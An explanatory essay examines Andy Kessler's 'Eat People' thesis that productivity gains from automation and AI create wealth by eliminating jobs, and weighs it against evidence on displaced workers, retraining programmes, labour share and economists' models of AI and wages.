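# Andy Kessler's "Eat People" and his case that automation, including AI, creates wealth by eliminating jobs

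## What did Kessler argue in Eat People?

Andy Kessler is an American writer on technology and markets. He designed chips at Bell Labs, worked as a semiconductor analyst on Wall Street and co-founded a hedge fund before turning to books and journalism. He now writes the "Inside View" column in the Wall Street Journal. In February 2011 he published *Eat People: And Other Unapologetic Rules for Game-Changing Entrepreneurs*. The book's business advice rests on the claim that a country grows richer by producing more with fewer workers, and that the people who lose their jobs along the way end up in better ones. In 2023 he applied the same argument, and the same phrase, to AI.

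The book came out in a bad job market. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in *The Employment Situation* (2011) that US unemployment in January was 9.0%, or 13.9 million people, of whom 6.2 million had been out of work for 27 weeks or more. Another 8.4 million were working part time only because they could not get full-time hours. Employers had added 36,000 jobs that month. Kessler opened a Wall Street Journal op-ed of 17 February, "Is Your Job an Endangered Species?", with that figure, which he called "lousy", as quoted in O'Hara's *Data Centers*. His explanation was that "Technology is eating jobs," which he thought was good news in the long run.

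Productivity is output per hour worked, so it rises when workers produce more in the same time or the same amount in less time. Shawn Sprague, an economist at the Bureau of Labor Statistics, gives the example of a factory whose workers go from making 20 cars an hour to 30 after getting new machinery and some training, a 50% gain. Creative destruction is the economist Joseph Schumpeter's name for growth in which new products and methods drive out old firms and jobs. *Commerce Is a People's Revolution*, a libertarian review of the book in Mises Daily, gives the example of the bookseller Borders, then newly bankrupt, whose customers had gone to Amazon. Technological unemployment is the lasting joblessness that people fear this process will cause if machines replace work faster than new work appears. Kessler celebrates creative destruction and denies that it leads to technological unemployment.

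### From productivity to "eating people"

Kessler gave the shortest version of his argument in *The Key to Your Company's Survival?*, a guest post for CBS News. He says an economy exists to raise people's living standards and can grow in two ways. Its population can grow, which means more people to feed and house, but nobody gets richer if all they do is each other's laundry. Or its productivity can grow, which Kessler considers the only source of wealth for a person or a society. Since productivity is output per hour of work, he concludes that the way to get rich is to produce more with fewer workers.

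Kessler writes that more workers "actually means lower productivity", but this is true only if output stays the same. A firm that doubles both its staff and its output is exactly as productive as before. Productivity can also rise without anyone leaving. Sprague's figures for American business show that it produced 42% more in 2013 than in 1998 with the same total of about 194 billion hours worked. Kessler's definition covers both a firm whose staff produce more and a firm that produces the same with fewer staff, but his slogan fits only the second.

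Kessler argued that entrepreneurs can get more from fewer people by "wasting" whatever has become cheap. According to David Seah (2011), in *Review: “Eat People” by Andy Kessler*, Kessler describes every economic era as having a key input whose price is plummeting, such as steel in the age of railways. The entrepreneur uses that input lavishly to save what is still scarce, which Kessler, following his friend the technology writer George Gilder, takes to be human time and ingenuity. In 2011 the cheap input was computing. According to figures from the book repeated in Mises Daily, a bit of memory cost about a dollar in 1968, while a $500 phone in 2011 held 128 billion bits.

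The examples in the CBS post all have this form. Google uses up hard drives and network connections and does the work of librarians. ATMs use up transistors and replace bank tellers, and travel websites use up bandwidth and replace travel agents. Kessler also writes that cheap electricity from the steam turbine made the vacuum cleaner possible in 1907, and sweepers lost their jobs, "though vacuum manufacturers were hiring". A middle-class family today has no cook, butler or laundress, but it owns the electrical equivalents, which cost less than a week of one full-time worker's pay.

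That last point is the best part of the case, because it shows that people gain from cheaper goods whatever happens to their wages. It also explains why Kessler does not judge an invention by the jobs it creates. The economist Don Boudreaux (2011), in *Innovation and Labor*, defended the same view in a letter to Slate that month. His colleague Tyler Cowen had noted that the iPod created fewer than 14,000 jobs in the United States, and thought people should applaud it for creating so much value with so little labour.

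The seventh of the book's rules is "Be Soylent – Eat People", after the film *Soylent Green*, in which people are eaten. Kessler writes under this rule that the best way to create productivity is "to get rid of people", in a passage that the business-book reviewer Bob Morris quotes in *Be soylent*. He then says he means "worthless jobs", which last only until somebody writes the code to make them obsolete. He calls an entrepreneur who does this a Free Radical. Seah gives an everyday example from the book. If you could renew your car registration instantly, without going to the Department of Motor Vehicles, you would, and a clerk there would lose a job because you wanted to save a few minutes.

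### Creators, servers and the five endangered classes

To identify worthless jobs, Kessler divides workers into creators and servers instead of blue-collar and white-collar. Creators raise productivity. In the op-ed excerpted in Growth Matters' *Why Technology Might make your Job Extinct* (2011), they write code, design chips, create drugs and run search engines. Servers support creators and one another by building homes, providing food, giving legal advice and staffing government offices. He predicts that many servers will lose their work to machines, computers and changes in how businesses run.

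He then sorted the servers, whose jobs he saw as at risk, into five classes. The law librarians' blog Out of the Jungle lists all five in *Are Lawyers Sponges?* (2011), and Time quotes his description of one class, the thieves, at more length.

| Class | Who belongs to it | Kessler's complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Sloppers | People who move things or information around, such as government clerks | Code can do the moving |
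| Super sloppers | People who sell goods such as Rolex watches | They mark up prices with gimmicks |
| Slimers | People in finance who smooth transactions | Electronic trading does it better and needs far fewer of them |
| Sponges | Lawyers, doctors, real estate brokers, cosmetologists | A test limits their numbers, so they can charge more |
| Thieves | Phone and cable companies, asbestos testers, regulatory inspectors | They live off a government mandate or franchise |

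Kessler's labels are deliberately rude. The Publishers Weekly reviewer of *Eat People* (2011) found useful ideas for readers who could get past its "derisive ideology", though most of those ideas were available elsewhere.

Kessler's use of "unproductive" for the whole list is a bigger problem than the rudeness. A builder who puts up as many houses this year as last doesn't raise productivity, so he isn't a creator. But the houses are output, and people would be worse off without them. An economy needs servers to produce things as well as creators to raise the rate at which others produce. Kessler seems inconsistent about this. According to Mises Daily, he ranks servers just below creators among the "makers" in the book, and classes the sponges and thieves as "takers". But in the CBS post he tells readers to work out whether they are "a Maker or Taker. A Creator or a Server", as if creators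 were the makers and servers the takers.

His evidence for the division was thin too. He pointed to the share prices of Apple, Netflix and Google, which had outperformed those of retailers and media companies over five years. The blog post *Regarding Endangered Jobs* (2011) replied that Netflix is a retailer, that Amazon is another and had also done well, and that Google had performed worst of the companies the post charted, beating only the S&P 500 index.

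### Unproductive jobs and protected jobs

The five classes mix two separate claims. Kessler's complaint against sloppers and slimers is that a machine could supply most of what they add more cheaply. His complaint against sponges and thieves is that the law shields their jobs from competition. A job can have either fault without the other. A surgeon may overcharge for a worthwhile operation because an exam keeps rivals out, while a clerk who retypes forms may do pointless work without any legal protection.

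The two claims also imply different futures for these jobs. Cheaper software will take a job that is merely expensive, but a licence that keeps outsiders from doing the work may keep out software too. So if lawyers are sponges, their jobs are, if anything, more likely to last.

Two days after the op-ed appeared, the law professor Larry Ribstein (2011), who broadly agreed with Kessler, asked in *Lawyers as sponges and thieves* how "mere technology" could remove an advantage that the law confers. Kessler's main example had been eDiscovery, software that scans litigation documents for keywords and phrases and so displaces lawyers and paralegals who read them for hundreds of dollars an hour. Kessler had also told readers to watch enrolment dwindle in law schools and medical schools. Ribstein argued that companies that make legal information products would push to change the rules, and that law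 graduates working for them or in corporate legal departments would add to the political pressure. He admitted that this would not be simple, because judges tend to favour the profession they come from.

Kobayashi and Ribstein, in *Law's Information Revolution*, developed the idea at length and described a purpose of licensing that Kessler's label leaves out. Clients usually cannot judge the quality of legal advice, at least until long afterwards, and licensing is meant to guarantee a minimum of competence. It also reduces the supply of lawyers and raises fees. If companies sold legal help as a standard product, such as a contract form or an advice program, many buyers and expert reviewers could test it, and clients would need less of that protection. But the rules that forbid non-lawyers to give legal advice hinder this market, which could make those rules unnecessary. (Ribstein had an interest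 here, having accepted a seat on the advisory council of LegalZoom, an online legal-services company.) He suspected much the same in medicine. Ribstein (2011), in *Doctors and lawyers*, wondered why doctors did not even use email with patients, and blamed privacy regulation along with licensing and ethics rules.

Walter Olson, a libertarian who was not writing about Kessler, argued in *Careful What You Unleash* (2011) that most licensing is effectively a racket against consumers, but he made an exception for litigation. Unlike a florist, whose customers come by choice, a litigator can force an unwilling opponent into court and make the opponent hand over private emails, at enormous cost. Olson suggested deregulating legal advice and the drafting of documents while keeping a check on the power to sue. Some of what looks like a guild privilege may therefore protect third parties, which Kessler's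 term "sponge" doesn't account for. The law librarians agreed that software would leave work for fewer lawyers, but doubted in 2011 that it could take over legal reasoning and writing.

### What happens to the displaced workers

Even if Kessler is right about which jobs will disappear, his argument requires the people who held them to find other work, and he was sure they would. When Wahl (2011), in *Interview with Andy Kessler about the Virtue of Eating People*, asked him about the title, he replied that society benefits whenever technology automates a class of jobs. He said that there is always room for new creators and that nobody should believe technology will bring "massive unemployment and an underclass", since "just the opposite happens every cycle". The Flagstaff Business News review quotes an equally confident line from the book, "in the long run, better jobs are created". In the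 op-ed, he added a condition, writing that the growth from new jobs always outweighs the drag from lost ones "if policy makers let it happen". This condition makes the prediction hard to test, because defenders can blame persistent unemployment on policy.

Kessler gives his fullest account of where the new jobs come from in a 2012 column, excerpted in The Objective Standard's *Andy Kessler Takes on Job Destroying Mandates* (2012). The office-supply chain Staples had opened 2,000 stores since 1986 and put distributors and brokers out of work, but he argued that its cheap supplies let hundreds of thousands of businesses expand. Apple employed just 47,000 people and Google under 25,000, but he said that by lowering the cost of doing business they had enabled other firms to hire hundreds of thousands, "even millions". On this account, the new jobs appear outside the company that did the automating.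 The mechanism is sensible, but we would have to count the losses as well as the gains to know whether it replaces all the lost jobs.

Suppose an economy has 100 workers who make 10 units each, or 1,000 in all. New software lets 80 of them make the same 1,000 units in the same hours, so productivity rises by a quarter, to 12.5 units per worker. If the other 20 stay idle, the economy is no richer, because it still has 1,000 units for 100 people.

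Suppose instead that the 20 find work in which they make 8 units each. Their 160 units raise total output to 1,160, or 11.6 per head. The economy is 16% richer, though these 20 people produce a fifth less than they used to and may well earn less. Their new jobs would be better in Kessler's sense only if they made more than 10 units each. Average output per employed worker is also lower (11.6) than when the 20 are idle (12.5). So the argument depends on displaced workers finding new jobs, and the productivity figure cannot show whether they have.

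The US had just experienced something close to the idle case. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, productivity grew 5.6% from the last quarter of 2008 to the last quarter of 2009, the fastest four-quarter rise in more than 35 years. Output fell by less than 1% and hours worked by about 6%, while unemployment approached 10%. When hiring picked up, productivity growth slowed to 1.1% a year. The episode shows that a country can get more output from each hour of work without getting richer. It isn't evidence that technology leaves people idle for good, because a recession caused the job losses.

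With the software, all 100 workers could instead keep their jobs and still produce 1,000 units by working 32 hours a week rather than 40. Peter Frase (2011), in *The Machines and Us*, gives this as one reason why machines need not lead to permanent mass unemployment. His other reason, which is close to Kessler's, is that people have kept inventing new occupations, as they did when most people were no longer needed on farms. Work-sharing would save the 20 jobs, but everyone would take the gain as free time rather than as the additional goods Kessler describes.

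Kessler's critics in 2011 mostly attacked the re-employment claim. *Regarding Endangered Jobs* questioned whether it was true and complained that he offered no statistics for it. The post also argued that counting jobs lost and gained would not settle the matter, and that one would need to compare the career-long earnings of different kinds of workers in each era. In the example, a count would find all 100 people in work but miss the 20 who had ended up worse off. A friendlier review, New York Journal of Books' *Eat People*, expected the new jobs to demand more skill and thought displaced workers might come out ahead if they retrained or moved on. Retraining or moving on would be hard, though, for a 55-year-old toll collector.

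Kessler told Wahl that the change could be "a huge disruption", and advised people to create it "rather than be run over by it". Seah liked the book but was uneasy about the people who lose their livelihoods through no fault of their own. He wrote that a standard of living that rises slowly over decades is not much consolation to them. Kessler addresses the morality of this disruption in his last chapter, where he argues that the pursuit of wealth raises everyone's standard of living. Seah thought that he had sidestepped the question a bit.

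## How did he apply the argument to AI?

OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 revived the fear of technological unemployment that Kessler had dismissed in 2011. He responded in a Wall Street Journal column, "Ignore the Hysteria on AI and Jobs". JVM Lending, a mortgage company, quotes the column's main paragraph in its blog post *Technology & Jobs*. The column dates from early May 2023. Kessler mentions IBM's plan to replace staff with AI, which was in the news that week according to That AI Thing's *weekend ai reads for 2023-05-05* (2023), and a reply to him appeared on 12 May.

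Kessler starts with a public radio interviewer who told him, "I'm against technology destroying careers and lives. It has to stop." He answers that typing pools, stenographers, compositors and typesetters are all gone, and that "New and better jobs are always created, yet no one believes it." He made almost the same claim in *Eat People*, but now he offers statistics for it, which his critics had asked for in 2011.

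### The forecasts and the statistics

According to JVM Lending, Kessler brings up two alarming numbers and says we have heard it all before. One is that automation puts 300 million jobs at stake. This number comes from a March 2023 Goldman Sachs report and estimates exposure to AI, meaning how much of an occupation's work AI could do or is used for. People in exposed jobs don't necessarily lose them. In January 2026, Goldman's economists still thought AI could eventually automate tasks that fill about a quarter of American work hours, but expected it to displace only 6–7% of jobs (AEI, 2026). That would still be around ten million people in the United States.

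The other number is IBM's 30%, which JVM Lending wrongly describes as a share of the company's consumer-facing workforce. IBM's chief executive was talking about some 26,000 back-office staff who don't deal with customers. He expected AI to replace 30% of them, or 7,800 people, within five years.

Kessler contrasts these forecasts with two figures about the past. A 2022 paper on automation and job categories estimated that roughly 60% of employment in 2018 was in job titles that did not exist in 1940. The same Goldman report attributed 85% of employment growth over the last 80 years to new positions that technology created.

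Goldman derived its figure from the paper's, so the two are one piece of evidence. US employment in 2018 was about 3.3 times its 1940 level, so growth since 1940 accounts for about 70% of the 2018 total. If new job titles account for 60% of that total, they equal about 85% of the growth (60 divided by 70). The calculation also attributes every new title to technology, although some new occupations come from changes in taste or law.

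The 60% figure is good evidence that an economy keeps creating new work for people over a lifetime. But it compares 2018 with 1940, when most of the people in the new jobs had not been born, so it doesn't show what happened to the typesetters. JVM Lending's blogger describes a school friend who typed for an insurance company, lost that kind of work to the word processor, and did very well with her own marketing company. The blogger suspects that most of the other typists found new careers too, which may be true, but Kessler still needs to show it.

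Rob Atkinson, who runs a technology think tank and is as optimistic as Kessler about automation, argues more directly against technological unemployment. In a November 2023 statement for the US Senate, he pointed out that American productivity had risen about sevenfold since 1900, while unemployment was no higher than it had been then. From 1850 to 2023, employment grew at the same rate as the labour force. If machines put people permanently out of work, employment would have grown more slowly than the labour force, though these figures can't show whether the new jobs were as good as the old ones.

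Kessler has also argued that AI will not become a thinking machine. In a column quoted in National Review's *AI*, he says computers win "in worlds of defined rules", such as chess and Go, but human life has no such rules. He still expects AI to "outpace humans in many areas". His scepticism about machine thinking does little to support his argument about jobs, since software that drafts a contract displaces the person who used to draft it whether or not it thinks. National Review's writer agreed with him about thinking machines but was gloomy about work, because AI will affect jobs higher up the scale of skill and status than most earlier inventions did. The writer accepted that replacement jobs may arrive one day, but asked what people who lose those jobs will do in the meantime.

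### Safety nets, but no basic income or robot tax

Kessler allows for a transition period in the May 2023 column. "Progress will always 'eat people,'" he writes, "which means we need education, training and temporary safety nets" to help workers move to better jobs. He also promised better jobs in 2011, but now he says workers need help to reach them.

Temporary support is enough if displaced workers end up in better jobs, and a permanent income for everyone would address a problem that Kessler doesn't think exists. JVM Lending summarises him as saying that we don't need a universal income. Five years earlier, in *A Universally Bad Idea*, Kessler (2018) had called universal basic income the most dangerous of the bad ideas then in circulation. He thought it would fail because of "the cycle of dependency built into it".

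One of his targets was an experiment planned by Sam Altman, then president of the startup incubator Y Combinator and now head of OpenAI. A thousand people would get $1,000 a month, and a control group of 2,000 might get $50. Researchers later ran the experiment with those amounts for three years. Eva Vivalt and colleagues (2024) reported in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* that the recipients worked about 1.3 hours a week less than the control group and that their labour market participation was 2 percentage points lower. Kessler was right that free money reduces work, but the effect was modest. It might be larger if people knew the payments would last for life.

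He was harsher about the American Solidarity Fund, a think tank's proposal for a national investment fund that would gradually acquire up to a third of the country's assets and pay every adult a dividend. The money would come partly from a 3% tax on the market value of public companies. Kessler predicted that companies would have little left to invest and that the fund would shrink as the stock market collapsed.

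The 2018 column ends by comparing employment then with employment in 1962. In February 1962 a reporter asked President Kennedy about an official estimate that machines would replace 1.8 million jobs a year, and Kennedy called full employment in an age of automation the major domestic challenge of the decade. Kessler writes that American payrolls had 55.2 million jobs that month and 149.5 million 56 years later. The population also grew, but by a much smaller percentage. Deming, Ong and Summers (2024) make the same point with a better measure, the share of the population in work, which is substantially higher than it was in 1964. That year President Johnson set up a commission on automation, which recommended a guaranteed minimum income to support workers through a wave of job losses that never came. But much of the rise in employment since then came from women taking paid jobs, so it does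 not simply reflect displaced workers finding new ones.

Kessler rejected a tax on robots in March 2017. Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates had proposed one the month before, partly to slow automation for a while and partly to pay for other kinds of employment, according to Quartz's *The robot that takes your job should pay taxes, says Bill Gates*. If a robot replaces a worker on $50,000 a year, the government loses the income tax. Kessler called the proposal the dumbest idea since Smoot and Hawley, the legislators behind the 1930 tariffs, in a column that MacDailyNews' *Bill Gates wants to tax ‘job-killing’ robots* (2017) quotes at length. His counterexample was spreadsheet software, including Microsoft's own Excel. When he started on Wall Street, people built financial models on giant sheets of paper with rulers and pencils. Spreadsheets ended those jobs, but he says firms then hired "hundreds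 of thousands more" to model the world.

It's a good example, but it depends on how much more of the product people want once it becomes cheaper. If software cuts the time needed to build a financial model by 90%, firms have to order ten times as many models to keep the same number of modellers employed. Banks apparently did want that many, but a town that automates its toll booths doesn't get ten times as many drivers.

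Gates returned to the idea in August 2026 and also proposed taxing AI tokens, the units of text in which AI companies measure use. He now stressed that an employer pays payroll tax on a worker's wages but can usually write off a robot at once. "The tax system nudges you toward replacing people with machines", he said (quoted in Fortune, 2026). Employers can deduct wages too, so the real difference is the payroll tax, which costs the employer about $3,800 a year on a $50,000 salary. Kessler's 2017 argument is a good objection to a tax meant to slow automation, but a weaker one to a tax that only cancels an existing bias towards machines. The government could also cancel that bias by cutting payroll tax.

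Kessler is also wary of government rules on AI safety. In *The Real AI Fear*, Kessler (2026) argued that liability does far more than regulation to make companies careful, and suggested that fear of lawsuits led BMW and Mercedes to pause a system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road.

### Objections from his own side

John Tamny, the editor of RealClearMarkets, liked everything in the May 2023 column except the sentence about safety nets. In RealClearMarkets' *Artificial Intelligence Doesn't Require a 'Safety Net'*, he argues that new jobs come from investment, which comes from the wealth people create when they produce more with fewer workers. He says eliminating jobs frees up capital for new ventures that hire people, and concludes that AI "is the ultimate safety net". On training, he argues that nobody knows which jobs AI will create, and that anyone who did would be a billionaire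 rather than a government official.

Tamny says that if jobs are being destroyed, others are "by definition" being created, but that isn't true by definition. His own example also suggests why the new jobs may not help the people who lost the old ones. He says capital has moved from Baltimore, Detroit and Flint to Austin, New York and Palo Alto, but a laid-off worker in Flint gets nothing from a new office in Austin unless he can move there and do the work. Tamny's point about ignorance is better, but it only counts against training, because a government can pay someone's rent for six months without knowing what that person will do next.

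Phil Gramm, a former US senator, and Michael Solon of the Hudson Institute argue from experience instead. In *Government Won't Help the AI Job Transition*, they wrote in early 2026 that earlier efforts to cushion workers had done little for them and raised costs for everyone else. They think that safety nets could leave millions of people idle. Like Kessler, they start from Schumpeter's creative destruction, but they take it to mean that a country gains most when workers move quickly from old jobs to new ones, and they expect income support to slow that move.

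Other free-market writers come closer to Kessler. R Street Institute's *The ‘fixed AI’ fallacy* backed him against Gates's robot tax, but recommended experiments with skills-based education and workplace benefits to help people adapt. Adam Thierer, also of R Street, conceded that past retraining programmes "have not fared well". Thierer (2023) still wanted tax deductions for retraining, apprenticeships and benefits that workers keep when they change jobs, along with looser occupational licensing. The licences that protect Kessler's "sponges" also keep out displaced workers who want to enter those professions.

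### Does retraining work?

The nearest American precedent for what Kessler wants is Trade Adjustment Assistance, a federal programme that gave training and extended unemployment benefits to people who lost their jobs to foreign competition. Mathematica's official evaluation for the Department of Labor, completed in 2012, supports Solon and Gramm. The evaluators matched participants with similar people who had claimed ordinary unemployment benefits, and found that participants still earned less than the comparison group four years after losing their jobs. But people who choose a long training course may have had worse prospects to begin with, and matching can't fully correct for that.

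Benjamin Hyman (2018) avoided this problem in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* Government investigators decided which groups of laid-off workers qualified for help. Some investigators were more lenient than others, and which one a group got was largely luck, so Hyman could compare workers who got help with similar workers who just missed out. Those who got help earned about $50,000 more in total over the next ten years, but their yearly advantage had disappeared by the end of the decade. The programme therefore helped them through the transition without leaving them permanently better paid, which is roughly what one would expect from a temporary safety net.

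The best results come from sector-based training, in which a provider works with employers in a growing field such as health care or IT and trains people for jobs those employers are trying to fill. Lawrence Katz and colleagues (2022), in *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?*, reviewed randomised trials of such programmes and found that they raised earnings by between a little over 10% and a third or more. This partly answers Tamny, because the providers could ask employers what they needed now and didn't have to predict the future economy. However, the programmes took low-wage workers and screened applicants. The same course might do much less for a 50-year-old paralegal who loses a well-paid job to AI, because she starts from a higher wage.

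In *How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?* (2025), Hyman and three colleagues studied workers closer to Kessler's subject. They used records of 1.6 million periods of federally funded job training between 2012 and 2023, and compared trainees from AI-exposed occupations with similar people who had received only help with job searches. Training raised the exposed workers' earnings, but by about 25% less than it did for workers from less exposed occupations. Trainees from exposed jobs who aimed for AI-intensive work gained 29% less than those who chose more general training, so "learn AI" was not the best advice for them. The trainees were not randomly assigned to training, and most finished before ChatGPT came out, when employers had hardly begun to use AI for the office jobs that many were training for.

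## Why do some economists expect AI to be worse for workers?

The economists who worry about AI and jobs agree with Kessler that rising productivity makes a country richer and that two centuries of automation did not end work. In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (2026), Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson of MIT write that nothing is fundamentally wrong with automation, which cuts costs and often benefits consumers.

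These economists also offer some evidence for optimism. In the United States, the labour share, which is the fraction of national income that goes to workers rather than owners of capital, rose during the first eight decades of the twentieth century, while machines spread through farms and factories. In 2020 workers received 60.5% of GDP in North America but 51.8% in sub-Saharan Africa, which has far less machinery.

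Some economists think that workers have mostly kept up because, while some inventions eliminated jobs, others created new work for people. They doubt that AI will create enough new work. Kessler, by contrast, thinks that eliminating jobs itself leads to better ones.

### The task model

Acemoglu developed the theory behind this view with Pascual Restrepo, now at Yale. Their 2019 paper, *Automation and New Tasks*, treats production as a set of tasks divided between people and machines. Automation transfers tasks from people to machines, which reduces the demand for labour (displacement). It also makes goods cheaper, so customers buy more and firms need more people for the remaining tasks. Some technologies also create new tasks in which people have the advantage, which brings labour back into production.

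If a robot could install electrical cable, electricians would lose that task, but cheaper wiring might lead to more building and more work for architects. Fibre-optic networks, by contrast, gave electricians new, complicated installations to plan and maintain.

In the model, the gains need not match the losses. Acemoglu and Restrepo attributed slower employment growth in the three decades before 2019 to faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, and to slower creation of new tasks and slower productivity growth.

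The model also implies that automation is worse for workers when the machine is only slightly cheaper than the person it replaces. Suppose a cashier costs a shop $20 an hour and a self-checkout machine does the same work for $19. The cashier loses $20 an hour in wages, but the shop saves only $1, so prices barely fall and customers have almost nothing extra to spend elsewhere. If the machine costs $2 an hour, the cashier still loses the job, but the shop saves $18, which somebody can spend on goods and services that other people produce. Acemoglu and Restrepo call the first kind of machine a "so-so" technology.

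Kessler has a decent answer to this. His entrepreneurs use inputs whose prices are falling fast, so a machine that saves $1 today should save much more in a few years. His own examples, such as search engines and spreadsheets, saved a lot of labour from the start. But a firm will install a machine as soon as it saves anything, so a cashier can lose their job before the larger savings arrive.

The savings from automation may not create enough work elsewhere, though Kessler said Staples and Apple created such work by lowering other firms' costs. Acemoglu and colleagues accept that the savings create some work, but they say studies of the United States since the Second World War tend to find that automation in one sector creates relatively little work in others. They admit that the effect is hard to measure.

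They also point to the British textile industry. Spinning machines made yarn cheap and at first raised demand for weavers, but factories then mechanised weaving too, and weavers' earnings fell by two-thirds in the early nineteenth century. British wages eventually grew as better jobs appeared in railways, engineering and offices. Kessler could cite this history in his favour, but many of the weavers would have been old or dead by then.

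### The labour share and the average wage

Even if every displaced worker finds a job, higher productivity need not raise pay. The average wage is total wages divided by the number of workers, which we can write as:

average wage = labour share × output per worker

Suppose each worker produces $100,000 of output a year and the labour share is 60%, so the average wage is $60,000. New machines then raise output per worker by 25%, to $125,000, but the labour share falls to 48%. The average wage is still $60,000, so the owners of capital receive the whole gain. Unlike in the example of the 100 workers, this happens without anyone becoming idle or moving to a worse job.

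This is only an accounting relationship, so we can't use it to predict the labour share. In the task model, automation lowers that share and new tasks raise it. According to Acemoglu and colleagues, the American labour share fell from 58% to 52% between 1981 and 2016, and in manufacturing it fell from 74% to 46%. If a factory workforce's share fell as far as it did in manufacturing, each worker would need to produce 61% more on average to keep the average wage the same.

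The national figure is much less alarming, and Kessler's side can make a good case from it. A fall in the labour share from 58% to 52% cancels a productivity gain of about 12%, but American businesses raised output per hour by 42% between 1998 and 2013 alone, so average pay still rose. Automation is probably not the only cause of the fall. Autor has also linked it to the growth of "superstar" firms that earn large revenues with few workers, which is how Kessler described Apple and Google in his 2012 column.

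But average wages include those of executives and surgeons, so they can rise even when other workers' wages don't. Acemoglu and colleagues note that real wages for Americans without a college degree have grown slowly since about 1980 and fell in some decades. Those workers did benefit from cheaper goods, as Kessler would say, but real wages already reflect that benefit because they are adjusted for consumer prices.

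### New work since 1940

Kessler's figure that 60% of employment is in job titles newer than 1940 comes from research that Autor led. In *New Frontiers*, Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024) used the index of about 35,000 titles that Census Bureau staff consult to classify the job titles people write on census forms. When staff keep finding a title that fits no existing entry, managers decide whether to add it. The researchers compared each decade's index with the one before and discarded titles that had only been reworded. For example, they counted airplane designer as new in 1950, mental-health counsellor in 1970 and fingernail technician in 2000.

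The Census Bureau doesn't record how many people hold each title, so the researchers assumed that if 30% of the titles in an occupation were new, 30% of its workers did new work. They call the results approximate. Some new titles also describe old work. For example, restaurants employed sommeliers long before the title entered the index in 2010. And the Bureau doesn't systematically remove extinct titles, so the index can't show how much work disappeared.

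The researchers then used the text of American patents issued between 1920 and 2018 to find out which inventions lead to new work. They classed a patent as automation if it resembled a description of the tasks in an occupation. They classed it as augmentation if it resembled the occupation's job titles, which indicate what its workers produce, because the invention could then extend or improve that output. Some patents counted as both. A 1976 patent for automatic mail processing matched the tasks of mail handlers, while a 1999 patent for strengthening fingernails matched the title of fingernail technician.

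Occupations with more augmentation patents gained more new job titles, but automation patents did not predict new titles. Employment grew by about 0.36% more over a decade in occupations with 10% more exposure to augmentation, and by about 0.42% less in those with 10% more exposure to automation. Autor and colleagues based these estimates on breakthrough inventions from two decades earlier to separate cause from coincidence. The damage from automation also seems to have grown since 1980 while the benefit from augmentation has not, although they warn that their measures are too rough to settle this.

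These results complicate Kessler's case because the new jobs in the study behind his own figure come from inventions that give workers more to do.

The study can't rule out a benefit that all occupations share, because it only compares occupations. If automation makes everyone a little richer and everyone spends more, the comparison will miss much of the resulting employment. The study does find that demand matters. Demographic changes that increased demand for an occupation's services led to new titles, and competition from Chinese imports led to fewer. So Kessler's mechanism could be creating jobs in occupations far removed from the ones being automated.

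The evidence is mixed on whether the new jobs are better. New work seems to pay more than existing work in the same occupation. Between 1940 and 1980, it appeared in much the same occupations as existing work, including middle-paid factory and office jobs. After 1980, it moved towards the professions and, for people without degrees, mostly towards low-paid personal and health services. A typist who lost her job in 1990 might have found that most of the good new jobs required a degree.

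Goldman Sachs's 85% rests on the same study, so it has the same limits. The report containing the figure, by Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues, is also less optimistic than the figure suggests. Just after giving it, they cite Acemoglu and Restrepo's finding that since the 1980s technology has displaced workers faster than it has created opportunities, and say that generative AI could reduce the demand for labour in the near term. Their forecast assumes that most displaced workers will find new jobs in "only slightly less productive positions", which is fairly hopeful but falls short of the better jobs Kessler promises.

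The 60% also accumulated slowly. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) breaks down Autor's data by decade. Job titles added in the 1980s accounted for 3.8% of work in 1990, and those added in the 1990s accounted for 11.4% in 2000. This could mean that the personal computer, which arrived in 1981, took a decade to create many jobs. But an earlier study by Jeffrey Lin, which measured new work differently, found that the share fell from 8.2% in 1990 to 4.4% in 2000, so we can't be confident about the timing.

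In both series, the new work created in a decade never exceeds 12% of employment. If AI displaces 6–7% of jobs over ten years, Goldman's recent estimate of total displacement, new work at the usual pace might be enough to replace them. If it takes over a quarter of all work in that time, new work would have to appear at least twice as fast as it did in the best decade.

### Could AI do the new jobs too?

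All these comparisons assume that people will be better than machines at the new tasks. Martin Ford, a software entrepreneur, questioned this in *The Lights in the Tunnel* (2009) and was still questioning it when *Eat People* came out. Economists usually think of machines as tools that make workers more productive, but Ford argued that once machines could do the work themselves, new industries would automate from the start, and people without wages would be unable to buy what the machines produced.

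Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee, then both at MIT, published *Race Against the Machine* in October 2011, eight months after Kessler's book. They were more hopeful than Ford and wanted entrepreneurs to find new ways of combining people with machines. But they argued that no economic law guarantees that everyone will benefit from progress. If nobody can think of a profitable use for a worker's skills, that worker can stay unemployed indefinitely, as happened to horses.

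A prediction of mass unemployment in the 2010s would have been wrong. The US unemployment rate was 9% when Kessler wrote and fell below 4% before the decade ended. This gives his case only limited support, because the software of the 2010s couldn't do most new jobs, and the argument that AI will be worse for workers is about machines that can.

Economists have since built models of artificial general intelligence (AGI), here meaning AI that can do all economically valuable work. In Korinek and Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), tasks vary in complexity, and machines can do increasingly complex ones over time. If there is a limit to how complex tasks can get, machines eventually reach it and wages collapse, however much people save. In one scenario, this takes five years. If there is no limit and enough very complex tasks remain, wages rise forever. The outcome therefore depends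 on how much very complex work there is, which nobody knows.

Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, explains that wages can grow for a while and then collapse before machines can do everything. At first, automation makes the remaining human work more valuable, because it complements a growing supply of machine output. Later, too many people compete for the tasks that remain. An economist with data only from the first period would see the rising productivity and wages that Kessler sees in history, and would have no warning of the collapse.

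In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) considers the long run, when computing power is abundant. In his model, wages converge to the value of the computing resources needed to do the same work, and the labour share falls towards zero. If $8 of computing can do an hour of bookkeeping, a human bookkeeper will earn about $8 an hour. Some people would still have jobs, because computing power has more important uses than doing all of today's work, much of which "may never be automated", Restrepo writes in a passage quoted by Fortune (2026). That supports the case against technological unemployment, but workers who keep their jobs because they aren't worth automating are not really what Kessler means by creators.

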